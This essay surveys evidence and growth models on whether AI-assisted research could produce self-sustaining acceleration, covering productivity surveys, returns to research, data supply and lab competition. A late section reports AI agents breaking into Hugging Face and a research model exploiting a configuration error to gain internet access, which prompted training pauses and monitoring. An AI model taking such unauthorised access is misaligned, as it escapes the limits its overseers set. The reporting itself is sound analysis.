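Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement of their own work. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's original trial, which took place close to March 2025, measured a slowdown. The trial and survey groups did different work, but the contrast is a reason to discount the later figures too.

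Value and speed differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a chart would take a researcher ten hours to make without AI and one hour with it, but is worth only as much as two hours of the researcher's usual work. Without AI, nobody would make the chart. With AI, the researcher makes it ten times faster, but the hour spent on it is only twice as valuable as a usual hour.

Anthropic reported a larger gain in its April 2026 document on the safety and abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff estimated their own productivity gain at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but they use it to calibrate their growth model. In another Anthropic survey, only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months' work on the tools around it.

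### From more code to faster progress

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic have published two measures that don't rely on staff judging their own productivity. As Cunningham and colleagues report them, the first is lines of code merged per engineer per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The second compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The second measure reflects judgement, which a count of code does not, but it doesn't show how much better the winning choices were.

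If coding takes a third of a researcher's time and combines with the rest of the job in Cobb-Douglas fashion, an eightfold increase in code only doubles the researcher's output (8^(1/3) = 2). In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI systems can write long programs where short ones would do.

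Researchers are also only one input to research effort. The company accounts suggested an elasticity of about 0.7 for experimental compute, which leaves 0.3 for labour. At 0.3, doubling every researcher's productivity raises research effort by only 23%, and quadrupling it raises effort by 52%. Any diminishing returns to effort would make the resulting improvement in algorithms smaller still.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its central estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is about twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

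That is a larger effect than the productivity figures suggest. With a labour elasticity of 0.3, doubling research effort through labour alone would require researchers to become ten times as productive. Labour may matter more than the company accounts imply, or agents may do a lot of work that no individual researcher counts as help. Outsiders can't easily check which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

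### The slow-corporations argument

No trial can yet show what would happen if AI systems replaced a company's whole research staff. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) approaches this question by imagining the opposite change. It is a more detailed relative of the thought experiment that Greenblatt put to Davidson about a company with slower staff. Three companies have the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but very different amounts of labour:

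| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a leading company | A typical mix after rapid hiring | The level of the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people. The essay guesses that NormalCorp would match everything SlowCorp achieved within a tenth of its year. If AutomatedCorp is faster than NormalCorp by the same factor that NormalCorp is faster than SlowCorp, full automation would speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. The essay's best guess is 20-fold.

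The argument therefore assumes that adding and cutting labour have roughly symmetric effects. Whether they do depends on sigma, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose labour and compute start with equal elasticities. With a sigma of 1, cutting labour 100-fold reduces research effort tenfold, and raising it 100-fold increases effort tenfold. With a sigma of 0.5, the cut reduces effort 50-fold but the increase only doubles it. Someone who believes that compute tightly limits research can therefore agree that SlowCorp would achieve very little and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

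The essay anticipates this objection. Its answer, much like Greenblatt's to Davidson, is that extra labour is unlikely to stop helping at exactly today's level. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same objection to the idea that researchers as fast as ours would speed up their progress. The essay also allows for duplicated work by comparing a fivefold cut in staff with a 50-fold increase.

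Another problem is that SlowCorp inherits methods designed for companies with far more labour. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and no sensible way to use them in a week. An industry that had always been short of labour would have automated much more of its experimentation and would waste less compute. SlowCorp's failure might therefore mostly reflect the suddenness of the change, in which case the tenfold guess would be too high. The essay gives reasons for its guesses but no measurements, so it is more useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs about labour than for estimating the return on labour.

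### Experiments that could settle more

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that historical data cannot resolve such disagreements. Counts of research papers miss ideas from other fields, and counts of a laboratory's own staff and chips miss the outside research it uses. They consider experiments the best way to get better evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal experiment would give teams within an AI company random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Random assignment would remove a weakness of company accounts, where the teams with the best prospects may also get the most resources. The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,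 or both.

The changes would have to be large to reveal much about sigma. If labour and compute start with equal elasticities, doubling one of them raises research effort 1.33-fold with a sigma of 0.5 and 1.46-fold with a sigma of 2. Managers' guesses are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish these two values of sigma. A tenfold increase would separate them much better, but few managers have experienced one.

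Cunningham and colleagues also wanted a randomised trial of what extra AI capability does for researchers, and METR has since piloted one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

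This design avoids asking anyone to work without AI, the main difficulty in METR's earlier trial. But reaching a given result 1.8 times as fast doesn't mean achieving 1.8 times as much in the same time. If progress slows towards the end of the eight hours, a small difference in the final result can correspond to several hours of work. The pilot also varied only the quality of AI help. Estimating sigma would require a trial that varied labour and experimental compute separately, and Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the missing evidence in September 2026.

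## Growth models in which AI improves AI research

AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors. A better algorithm therefore improves both the model that uses it and the research that model does. The size of the second improvement depends on how much the models help with research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If the feedback is strong enough, it produces self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or physical compute. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

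### The condition for acceleration

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the 20th century while the number of researchers multiplied. GATE uses a version of it for software:

growth rate of A = theta × R^lambda × A^(−beta).

Lambda is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. With beta above zero and constant research effort, growth slows as A rises.

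Suppose research effort doubles every year. Then the total research done so far also doubles every year. For A to grow at a steady rate, A^beta must rise as fast as R^lambda, so A doubles lambda/beta times a year. This ratio is the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

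growth rate of A = constant × A^(lambda − beta).

Growth speeds up if lambda is larger than beta, that is, if r is above one. For this to happen, doubling all the research done so far has to more than double the efficiency of the algorithms.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four.

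| | Papers needed for successive doublings | Months per doubling | Long-run r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles out | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Steady growth | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. In the last one, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding them, so the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Real progress would hit some limit first, and r would fall below one as progress approached that limit.

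### Estimates from software records

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. They rely mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which gives an r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems.

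Eth and Davidson's broadest comparison covers algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm in one study improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of 4. They rightly distrust this figure, because few of the people with those jobs and degrees were inventing algorithms.

They then adjust for gains that the records miss. Fine-tuning, better tools and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, which could as much as double r. New capabilities could double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing, because past researchers had more compute for experiments each year and could look for algorithms that work only at the latest scale.

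These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine whether progress is expected to accelerate. Eth and Davidson conclude that acceleration is "at least decently likely" if AI research is fully automated and hardware stays fixed, but that nobody can be confident either way.

The first year after automation could bring rapid progress whatever the value of r. The chips that train a frontier model can run a huge number of copies of it, so Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite improvement in less than three months.

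Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated that r was between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that at those values, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months if r stayed constant and nothing else held research back.

### Is today's feedback strong enough?

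Full automation may be years away, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the help that AI already gives is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A small improvement in algorithms makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and extra effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if

return to research × elasticity of research effort with respect to capability × elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

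The return to research, r as before, equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R when algorithms improve at a roughly steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of R by averaging the growth of researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI agents, weighted by spending. They put both algorithmic improvement and the growth of research effort at 3× a year, so r is 1.

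They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how capability responds to better algorithms. They define capability as e^ECI, so each additional ECI point raises capability by the same percentage. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives an elasticity of about 6.5, or 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. They assume that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does, which would not hold if the gains from better algorithms depended on scale.

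They have almost no evidence on the remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

To compare this with experience, they note that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, trials had found no clear gain from AI help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out at 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

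The 9% is probably still too high, because the staff probably overestimated their gains and labour is only one part of research effort. With the labour elasticity of 0.3 from the company accounts, a fourfold gain adds less than 3% per point.

Another suggested way to measure the missing elasticity is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor for how well greater capability substitutes for running more copies. Older studies of training and inference compute put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. A developer would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. No company has published the share it spends this way.

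Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues also judge that current gains are below the threshold for self-sustaining progress and that newer systems are likely approaching it.

### If algorithms are improving faster

The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Estimates of this rate range from about 3× to 10× a year or more. The first row below is Cunningham and colleagues' result, and the other rows extend their calculation.

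| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Capability elasticity | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 6.5 | 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 5.2 | 19% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 3.6 | 13% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey, so the model would imply that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

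But faster algorithmic progress also changes the capability elasticity. The recent rise of 14 ECI points a year took a 15-fold increase in effective compute if algorithmic progress was threefold, and a 50-fold increase if it was tenfold, so in the tenfold case each percentage gain in effective compute added fewer points. The last two rows use elasticities that fit the 14-point trend, and the threshold at tenfold progress is 13%, again above 9%. The original conclusion is therefore more robust than changing only the first term would suggest.

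The feedback matters to a developer's budget even when it is too weak to sustain acceleration. If the 9% is accurate, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. A lasting 1% increase in research effort would then eventually raise effective compute by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%, compared with 1% without feedback, because the better models do more research.

The same multiplier applies to the return on training compute, because in this model a more capable AI system contributes more research whether its capability came from better algorithms or a larger training run. Feedback therefore raises the returns on research and training compute without changing the ratio between them. It would raise the return on research more if better algorithms also made the AI systems that do research cheaper to run, which a larger training run doesn't do by itself.

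### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI distinguishes cheaper AI researchers from more capable ones in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it means that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

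His model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Better work on a task that AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency. The tasks are complements, so research needs some of each. Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly argues that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks.

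Efficiency can't make up for a lack of capability, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed

L ÷ (share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1 − sigma)).

Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, sigma, at 0.61. At that value, if AI could do half of all tasks and never learned to do more, research effort would rise at most sixfold, however cheap the AI became.

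Greater AI capability can't make up for a lack of efficiency. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of another 1,000. If the AI systems learn to do more kinds of task, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Its research effort can't exceed the work of 2,000 people unless the AI systems need less compute for the same work.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two separate returns to be above one:

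efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort,

capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − sigma) × growth of research effort].

In the long run, the smaller return determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Tadepalli estimates the growth of efficiency as a weighted average of four figures. Half the weight goes to the fall in the inference compute needed for a given score on difficult science questions, about 3.2× a year. The other half goes to three estimates based on training. The average is a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5×. Staff at leading companies grew at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4×. The efficiency return is the ratio of the two rates, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

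Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He then estimates how working time is spread across tasks of different lengths, using METR's timings of skilled people on 96 tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. He puts the capability return at 3.45.

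Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible range of each input:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

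Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would also remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

The central estimate of 1.07 could easily be below one. Using the inference figure alone would raise it to 1.36. Another of the four figures counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale, and using that one alone would lower the estimate to 0.1. The choice of denominator, research effort, matters as much. Tadepalli's central estimate of research effort counts only staff. Including experimental compute, as he does at the upper end of his range, raises the growth rate of research effort from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers the efficiency return to 0.8.

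The capability estimate has a larger margin for error, but it relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Either including tasks of one to four hours or setting sigma to zero would cut the return from 3.45 to about 1.4, and doing both would cut it to about 0.5.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is too weak, while Tadepalli's central estimates barely meet his conditions. Their calibrations have similar returns to research, 1 in one and 1.07 in the other. The results differ because the calibrations differ in how much a 1% improvement in algorithms adds to research effort.

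Cunningham and colleagues estimate from recent experience that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.56% to research effort, even with the generous survey figure. Tadepalli calculates the long-run effect, when AI does nearly all research tasks and the same gain adds close to 1%. Multiplying by the return to research gives 0.56 for the present and 1.07 for the long run. A company could therefore fail the test today and pass it later, even if ideas remain just as hard to find.

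Tadepalli's long-run analysis also leaves out experimental compute. Suppose experimental compute has an elasticity of 0.7 and the chip supply stops growing. More efficient AI researchers would then expand only the labour part of research effort, and his return of 1.07 would fall to about 0.3. The return would not fall if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments at the same rate, as Eth and Davidson think they might. It would still fall if only frontier-scale experiments were useful, though Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed.

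Agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They use many of the same estimates of algorithmic progress and staff growth, and some of their authors work together. Davidson, for example, is one of Chan's co-authors.

Forecasters have expected less acceleration than the simulations show. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, according to Cunningham and colleagues. These forecasts are now more than a year old, and they apply only to the period up to 2029, whereas Tadepalli's conditions have no time limit.

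### Feedback through the rest of the economy

All the calculations so far hold physical compute fixed. But more capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips, and it can also help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both effects. In the model, advances in one area of research help other areas, and higher output finances more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

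Two loops can do this even if each would fizzle out alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software improvement by 0.9% and the pace at which the company adds chips by 0.3%. A 1% increase in chips raises the pace of adding chips by 0.5% and the pace of software improvement by 0.3%. Neither loop sustains itself, since 0.9 and 0.5 are both below one. Together they accelerate if the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls:

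0.3 × 0.3 > (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.09 > 0.05.

A software loop slightly below the threshold could therefore still be part of an accelerating system, so the difference between 1.07 and 0.99 matters less than it appears to.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on recent AI progress, in which AI automates all software research and 5% of research and production tasks elsewhere. The model reaches a singularity, where its output becomes infinite, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

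The loop through the economy is slower than the one through software because companies have to build factories and data centres. A single developer can avoid part of this delay by buying a larger share of existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about 3× a year, although investors still fund most of these companies' spending. The strength of the economic loop therefore depends partly on how investors respond to better models, which nobody has measured.

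### How long acceleration could last

Acceleration may not continue after the condition is first met. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part initially uses half of the total compute, making one part ten times more efficient cuts the total by 45%. Even if that part needed no compute, the total would fall only by half. AI progress would speed up, then stall until AI or people improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

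Accelerating growth does not have to end in a singularity. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that whether it does depends on the form of the equation. When AI does the research, the Jones equation makes the speed of improvement proportional to A^(1 + lambda − beta), so A reaches infinity in a finite time if the exponent is above one. If the speed is proportional to A × ln A instead, growth is still faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date.

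That case would count as self-sustaining acceleration under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, because the growth rate keeps rising. It would fail Tadepalli's stricter definition, which requires the growth rate to keep rising by some minimum percentage for each 1% gain in technology. The historical data can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because people did nearly all the research in the period the data cover.

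Ord also argues that such models describe an efficiency explosion but do not model the growth of intelligence itself. They count how many AI researchers a company can run, but AI systems could also make successors that are better at research than any number of copies of themselves. He therefore regards these models as something like a lower bound.

His main objection is about generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. In the usual equations, every improvement helps research immediately. But if each new generation takes three months to train, there can be only four a year, so progress stays finite however large each improvement is. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

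Eth and Davidson suggested that better algorithms could shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. Developers may also be able to improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. But cutting a three-month training run to one day would use up a 90-fold gain in efficiency, leaving none of it to make the new model more capable.

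## What the models leave out

### Capability as one number

Most of the growth models describe AI capability with a single number, such as effective compute in GATE or the ECI in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. In these models, when that number rises, AI gets better at research and at everything else. In practice, a developer's AI systems might get much better at speeding up code but only slightly better at running a project.

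Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so algorithms can improve faster and faster whatever happens to the broad ones. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well,

research feedback + change in pass-through > 1.

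The research feedback is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further improvement. The pass-through is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises broad capabilities. The second term is the percentage change in the pass-through when algorithms improve by 1%, and it is negative if each further 1% improvement helps ordinary work less than the last.

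Suppose the research feedback is 1.2 and the change in pass-through is −0.3. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%, but the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by 7%. After a 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, algorithms are improving at 2.5 times their original rate, while broad capabilities are growing 37% more slowly. A model that uses a single number for capability would predict that both accelerate.

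This could happen because AI helps most where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in making models cheaper to run than in designing new architectures. Some of the easy gains are also limited. Code that already runs at half of a chip's possible speed, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most evidence on reasoning techniques still came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about how far the gains would spread.

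A single number therefore tends to overstate the return on research, particularly on research by AI agents. It also overstates the economic feedback, since customers pay mostly for broad capabilities and their money helps to buy chips. This matters less when the question is only whether algorithmic progress will accelerate, because that condition doesn't depend on broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues also call their two-way split a strong simplification. A system good only at optimisation might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

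### Data supply

The formula F(A × T) for capability assumes that a developer can always find enough suitable data for the compute it buys. GATE and the calibrated versions of the Jones equation make the same assumption.

According to the corrected Hoffmann equation, a shortage of data hardly affects the return on the next 1% of compute at Chinchilla's size, but it matters more at larger scales. With 100 times as much compute, another 1% lowers the loss by 0.00012 if data has grown along with the model, but by only 0.00006 if the developer still has only Chinchilla's data. Scarce data therefore reduces the return on compute most for developers with the largest budgets. It also raises the return on research that gets more out of each training example or produces new ones.

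Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets have grown about 2.5× a year, and they consider it unclear whether there will be enough data after 2030. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in their 2024 study that most algorithmic progress works like an increase in data, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite this argument, but the study is weak support for optimism because Whitfill suspected that its exponent for data was far too low.

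Training environments are one way around the shortage. These are collections of tasks, such as programming problems or proofs, whose answers a computer can check. The model produces its own training material by attempting the tasks, so the developer can turn compute into data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this kind of reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Environments have raised the return on compute for tasks with checkable answers.

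AI models still struggle with tasks that have no clear right answer to check against. Data about the physical world is scarce. Developers of "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, want first-person video of everyday tasks, and some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. The supply of this video depends on how many people the start-ups hire, so buying more chips does not increase it.

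If Millidge is right about what improved recent benchmark scores, synthetic data seems to have helped too, but nobody has published a good measure of how its returns diminish. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of what AI companies spend on data, so outsiders can't compare the return on a dollar of data with the return on a dollar of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues include data in a fuller version of their model but not in the calibration. They point out that adding it doesn't change the condition for acceleration, because a shortage would appear as a lower elasticity. This is a reasonable defence of an estimate for today, but an elasticity measured while data was plentiful would be too high if data later became scarce.

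### Rivals and safety spending

GATE has one planner for the whole world, and the equal-return rule describes one developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Gan, has several competing laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe. Each divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research includes training stronger models, so the paper can't be used to compare compute for research with compute for training. It is about how much compute the laboratories move from customers to research and training combined because they are competing.

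Gan follows a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability advances at a speed of

productivity of current models × (compute for capability research)^0.5.

The exponent is the research elasticity, which corresponds to lambda. Gan assumes rather than estimates a value of one half, at which quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The models' productivity rises tenfold over the period, and each laboratory's compute doubles every six months.

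A laboratory that puts 50% of its compute into capability research finishes in 18 months. If it halves that share, it finishes in 22.1 months. It would take 25.5 months with a fixed stock of chips, but the stock grows, so a slower laboratory has more compute when it reaches the later stages.

The laboratory that wins commercial leadership receives a prize, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all of them, but when three laboratories compete, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own research adds. In the table below, 5% of compute always goes to safety research, and what remains goes to customers.

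| | Capability research | Customers | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing laboratories | 11% | 84% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing laboratories | 50% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing laboratories | 95% | 0% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 94.67% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 94.94% | 69 months | 6% |

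Gan chose the strength of the contest to make three laboratories spend 50% on research, so that figure isn't a finding. The other rows show how much the split changes with the competition. If one of the three laboratories slows to the common rule's pace on its own, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%.

When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, the share for capability research also rises, from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. Laboratories have less to lose from hurrying when the industry is safer, so they hurry more. This offsets part of the safety gain, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

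The shares are so extreme because the laboratories in the model earn nothing from serving customers. Gan left out that revenue to isolate the incentive to hurry, but real companies need it to buy chips and could hardly stop serving customers. The 75% probability of catastrophe is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If it were 25%, three laboratories with no reward for speed would put 5.2% of their compute into research instead of 0.33%.

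Competition makes research and training each worth more to a developer than they add to overall AI progress. It probably favours whichever brings a lead sooner. Research loses its competitive value if the results spread. In Gan's limiting case, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of the common rule.

### Pauses and safety requirements

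Safety can take time as well as compute. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model, and said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

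OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The company also had to move research workloads to more secure systems, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

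OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A return model would count the extra capability as progress as soon as training ended, even though customers couldn't use it.

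The growth models don't account for weeks when a developer can't use chips it owns. Training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve about 3× a year, so a two-week pause that delayed everything would leave the developer with about 10% less effective compute at any later date than it would otherwise have had. A six-week pause would leave it with 27% less. These are upper limits, because a pause doesn't necessarily stop all work. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest run was on hold in August, though many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet the new security requirements.

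Monitoring uses compute continuously. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, so the same chips do about 17% less work. If this overhead applied to all experimental compute, and the elasticity of research effort to that compute were 0.7, research effort would be 12% lower.

Safety requirements affect large reinforcement learning runs most. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any such run at the frontier. A small pretraining experiment wouldn't need this documentation, so the rule would favour small-scale research. But agents that do research also use tools, and OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra, so research has safety overhead too.

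OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. A Japanese news report on the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Slower releases delay revenue from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so they reduce the return on both without clearly favouring either.

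OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI was arguing for standards that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to stress the disadvantage. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident. Cunningham and colleagues discuss political and regulatory barriers as reasons to expect less acceleration, but only qualitatively. A model term for pauses would be hard to calibrate from so few examples.

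### Rare breakthroughs

A fitted curve spreads rare discoveries evenly over the years. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone discovers an architecture that makes training 100 times more efficient. The geometric mean gain is 1.6× a year, so a smooth curve would predict a tenfold gain over five years. But there would be a 59% chance of no gain and a 41% chance of a gain of 100-fold or more. GATE and the models based on the Jones equation all represent the gains from research as smooth in this way.

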